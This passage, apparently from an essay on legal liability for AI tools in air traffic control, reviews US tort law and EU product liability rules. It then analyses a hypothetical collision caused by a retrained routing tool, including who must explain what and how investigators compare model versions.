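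The airline carries the burden of proof here, so if it relies on an opaque routing tool and can't show why it accepted a route, it will find it harder to prove that it was careful. It may then try to recover what it paid from others, such as the software supplier or the air traffic service. The Convention does not cover passengers whose whole journey is within one country, so two people in neighbouring seats may have different rights.

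In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for the negligence of its employees, including controllers. The government can admit fault quickly when the facts are clear. In December 2025, less than 11 months after the collision near Reagan National Airport, it told a court that it had breached its duty of care and so caused the accident. It said that a controller had failed to follow a procedure for keeping aircraft apart visually, and that the Army helicopter crew had failed to see and avoid the airliner. It also suggested that others might share the blame.

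The Act has an exception for decisions that involve policy judgement, which the Supreme Court applied in 1984 to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. A court might likewise treat the decision to buy and introduce a routing tool as policy, but a manager's breach of a written procedure as ordinary negligence. Families would then have to base their case on the manager's breach, even if releasing the tool was the more serious mistake. The manager would not normally have to pay, but would still be blamed, which would recreate the moral crumple zone.

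The Act doesn't cover the negligence of contractors, so families would have to sue the supplier separately. A supplier may escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. The Supreme Court created this defence for military equipment, and courts disagree about extending it to civilian products. Even where courts allow the defence, a supplier might struggle to show that a neural network's behaviour met a precise specification, since ordinary certification fails for these networks because they lack one.

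### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for death, injury and some other losses without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They still have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm.

Several of the directive's provisions suit self-improving systems. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, which contradicts Matthias's conclusion as far as compensation is concerned. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if an update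 under its control caused the defect. An update or continued learning that substantially changes a product can make it count as newly released, so retraining may bring an older system under the new rules.

The directive also addresses opacity by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

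Some countries allow a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers missed the flaw is not enough. A supplier would have trouble using this defence if a longer test or a better check of the training data would have revealed the problem.

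The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over someone's fault rather than a defective product. Courts would have presumed, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against an air traffic service that used an AI tool carelessly still depend largely on national law.

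The EU's AI Act adds little to this, because it regulates AI systems and does not create a right to compensation. Most of its duties for high-risk systems apply to aviation products only indirectly. The Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA is preparing its own AI rules. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 kept this arrangement.

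### A retrained routing tool and a collision

Suppose the Federal Aviation Administration uses a routing tool from a private supplier. On Monday the supplier releases version 15, retrained on last summer's traffic. That summer, traffic managers often diverted flights by hand to keep one sector from overloading. The training data included the resulting light traffic but not the diversions, so version 15 learned that the sector nearly always has room.

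On Thursday, storms close the neighbouring routes. The tool predicts that its plan will put 14 aircraft in the sector at once, within the limit of 16. A traffic manager approves the plan after 30 seconds. In fact, 22 aircraft arrive. The controller misses a conflict, the crews' last attempt to avoid each other fails, and a flight from Frankfurt collides with a domestic one.

The FAA already holds that AI is never accountable, so nobody can end the inquiry by blaming the tool. Several people and organisations owe an explanation, and each needs different records.

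| Who | What they have to explain | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | What they saw and which instructions they gave | Radar, radio and screen recordings |
| Traffic manager | Why they approved the plan | The plan as displayed, other forecasts available, the time allowed |
| Air traffic authority | Why it accepted version 15 and relied on that manager to check it | Test results, approvals, staffing, training, reviews of past overrides |
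| Supplier | What changed after version 14 and how it checked the data | Both versions, all training data and settings, tests, reports of known faults |
| Airlines | Why they accepted the routes and how their crews responded | Dispatch files, flight recorders, maintenance and training records |

Investigators can learn a lot without understanding the network's weights. They run version 14, from before the retraining, on Thursday's data. It predicts 21 aircraft, so the retraining made the forecast worse. They then train a new copy without last summer's data, and it predicts 20. This suggests the summer data caused the error, and the managers' logs show what was missing from that data. If the supplier had kept only version 15, investigators could show that the forecast was wrong but not that the retraining was to blame.

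The airline, the government and the supplier could each end up paying part of the compensation. If the death of a passenger on the Frankfurt flight leaves a family with a loss of $3 million, the airline owes roughly the first $200,000 whatever the investigators find. To avoid paying the other $2.8 million, it has to prove that it was not negligent or that others were solely at fault. If it pays the full amount and a court later assigns 50 percent of the fault to the government, 40 percent to the supplier and 10 percent to the airline, the airline could seek to recover $2.7 million from the other two where the law allows it. The family of a passenger on a purely domestic journey would probably have to prove negligence by the airline or the government, or bring a product claim against the supplier.

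If the aircraft had collided over Germany, and the tool had been released there after 9 December, both families could sue the supplier under the new product liability rules. They would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as the comparison between versions 14 and 15. But if the supplier refused a court's order to hand over the old version, the court would presume that the tool was defective.

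Whether anyone deserves punishment depends on what people knew. If an engineer had reported the missing diversions and an executive released version 15 anyway, the executive would be an obvious person to blame. If the supplier had tested the data by every accepted method and found nothing, and the authority had staffed the job properly, there might be no one to blame. That would be a real responsibility gap, though a narrow one, because the families could still receive compensation and an explanation.

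In this case the authority had not staffed the job properly, since its manager had only 30 seconds to check the plan. The NTSB's accident reports do not assign legal blame, and US courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a damages claim, so the families' lawyers would have to obtain the underlying records. House Democrats have asked whether anyone logs overrides of SMART, but a log of approvals matters just as much here. Without a record of the time allowed and the forecast displayed, the clearest fact in the file would be that the manager approved the plan.
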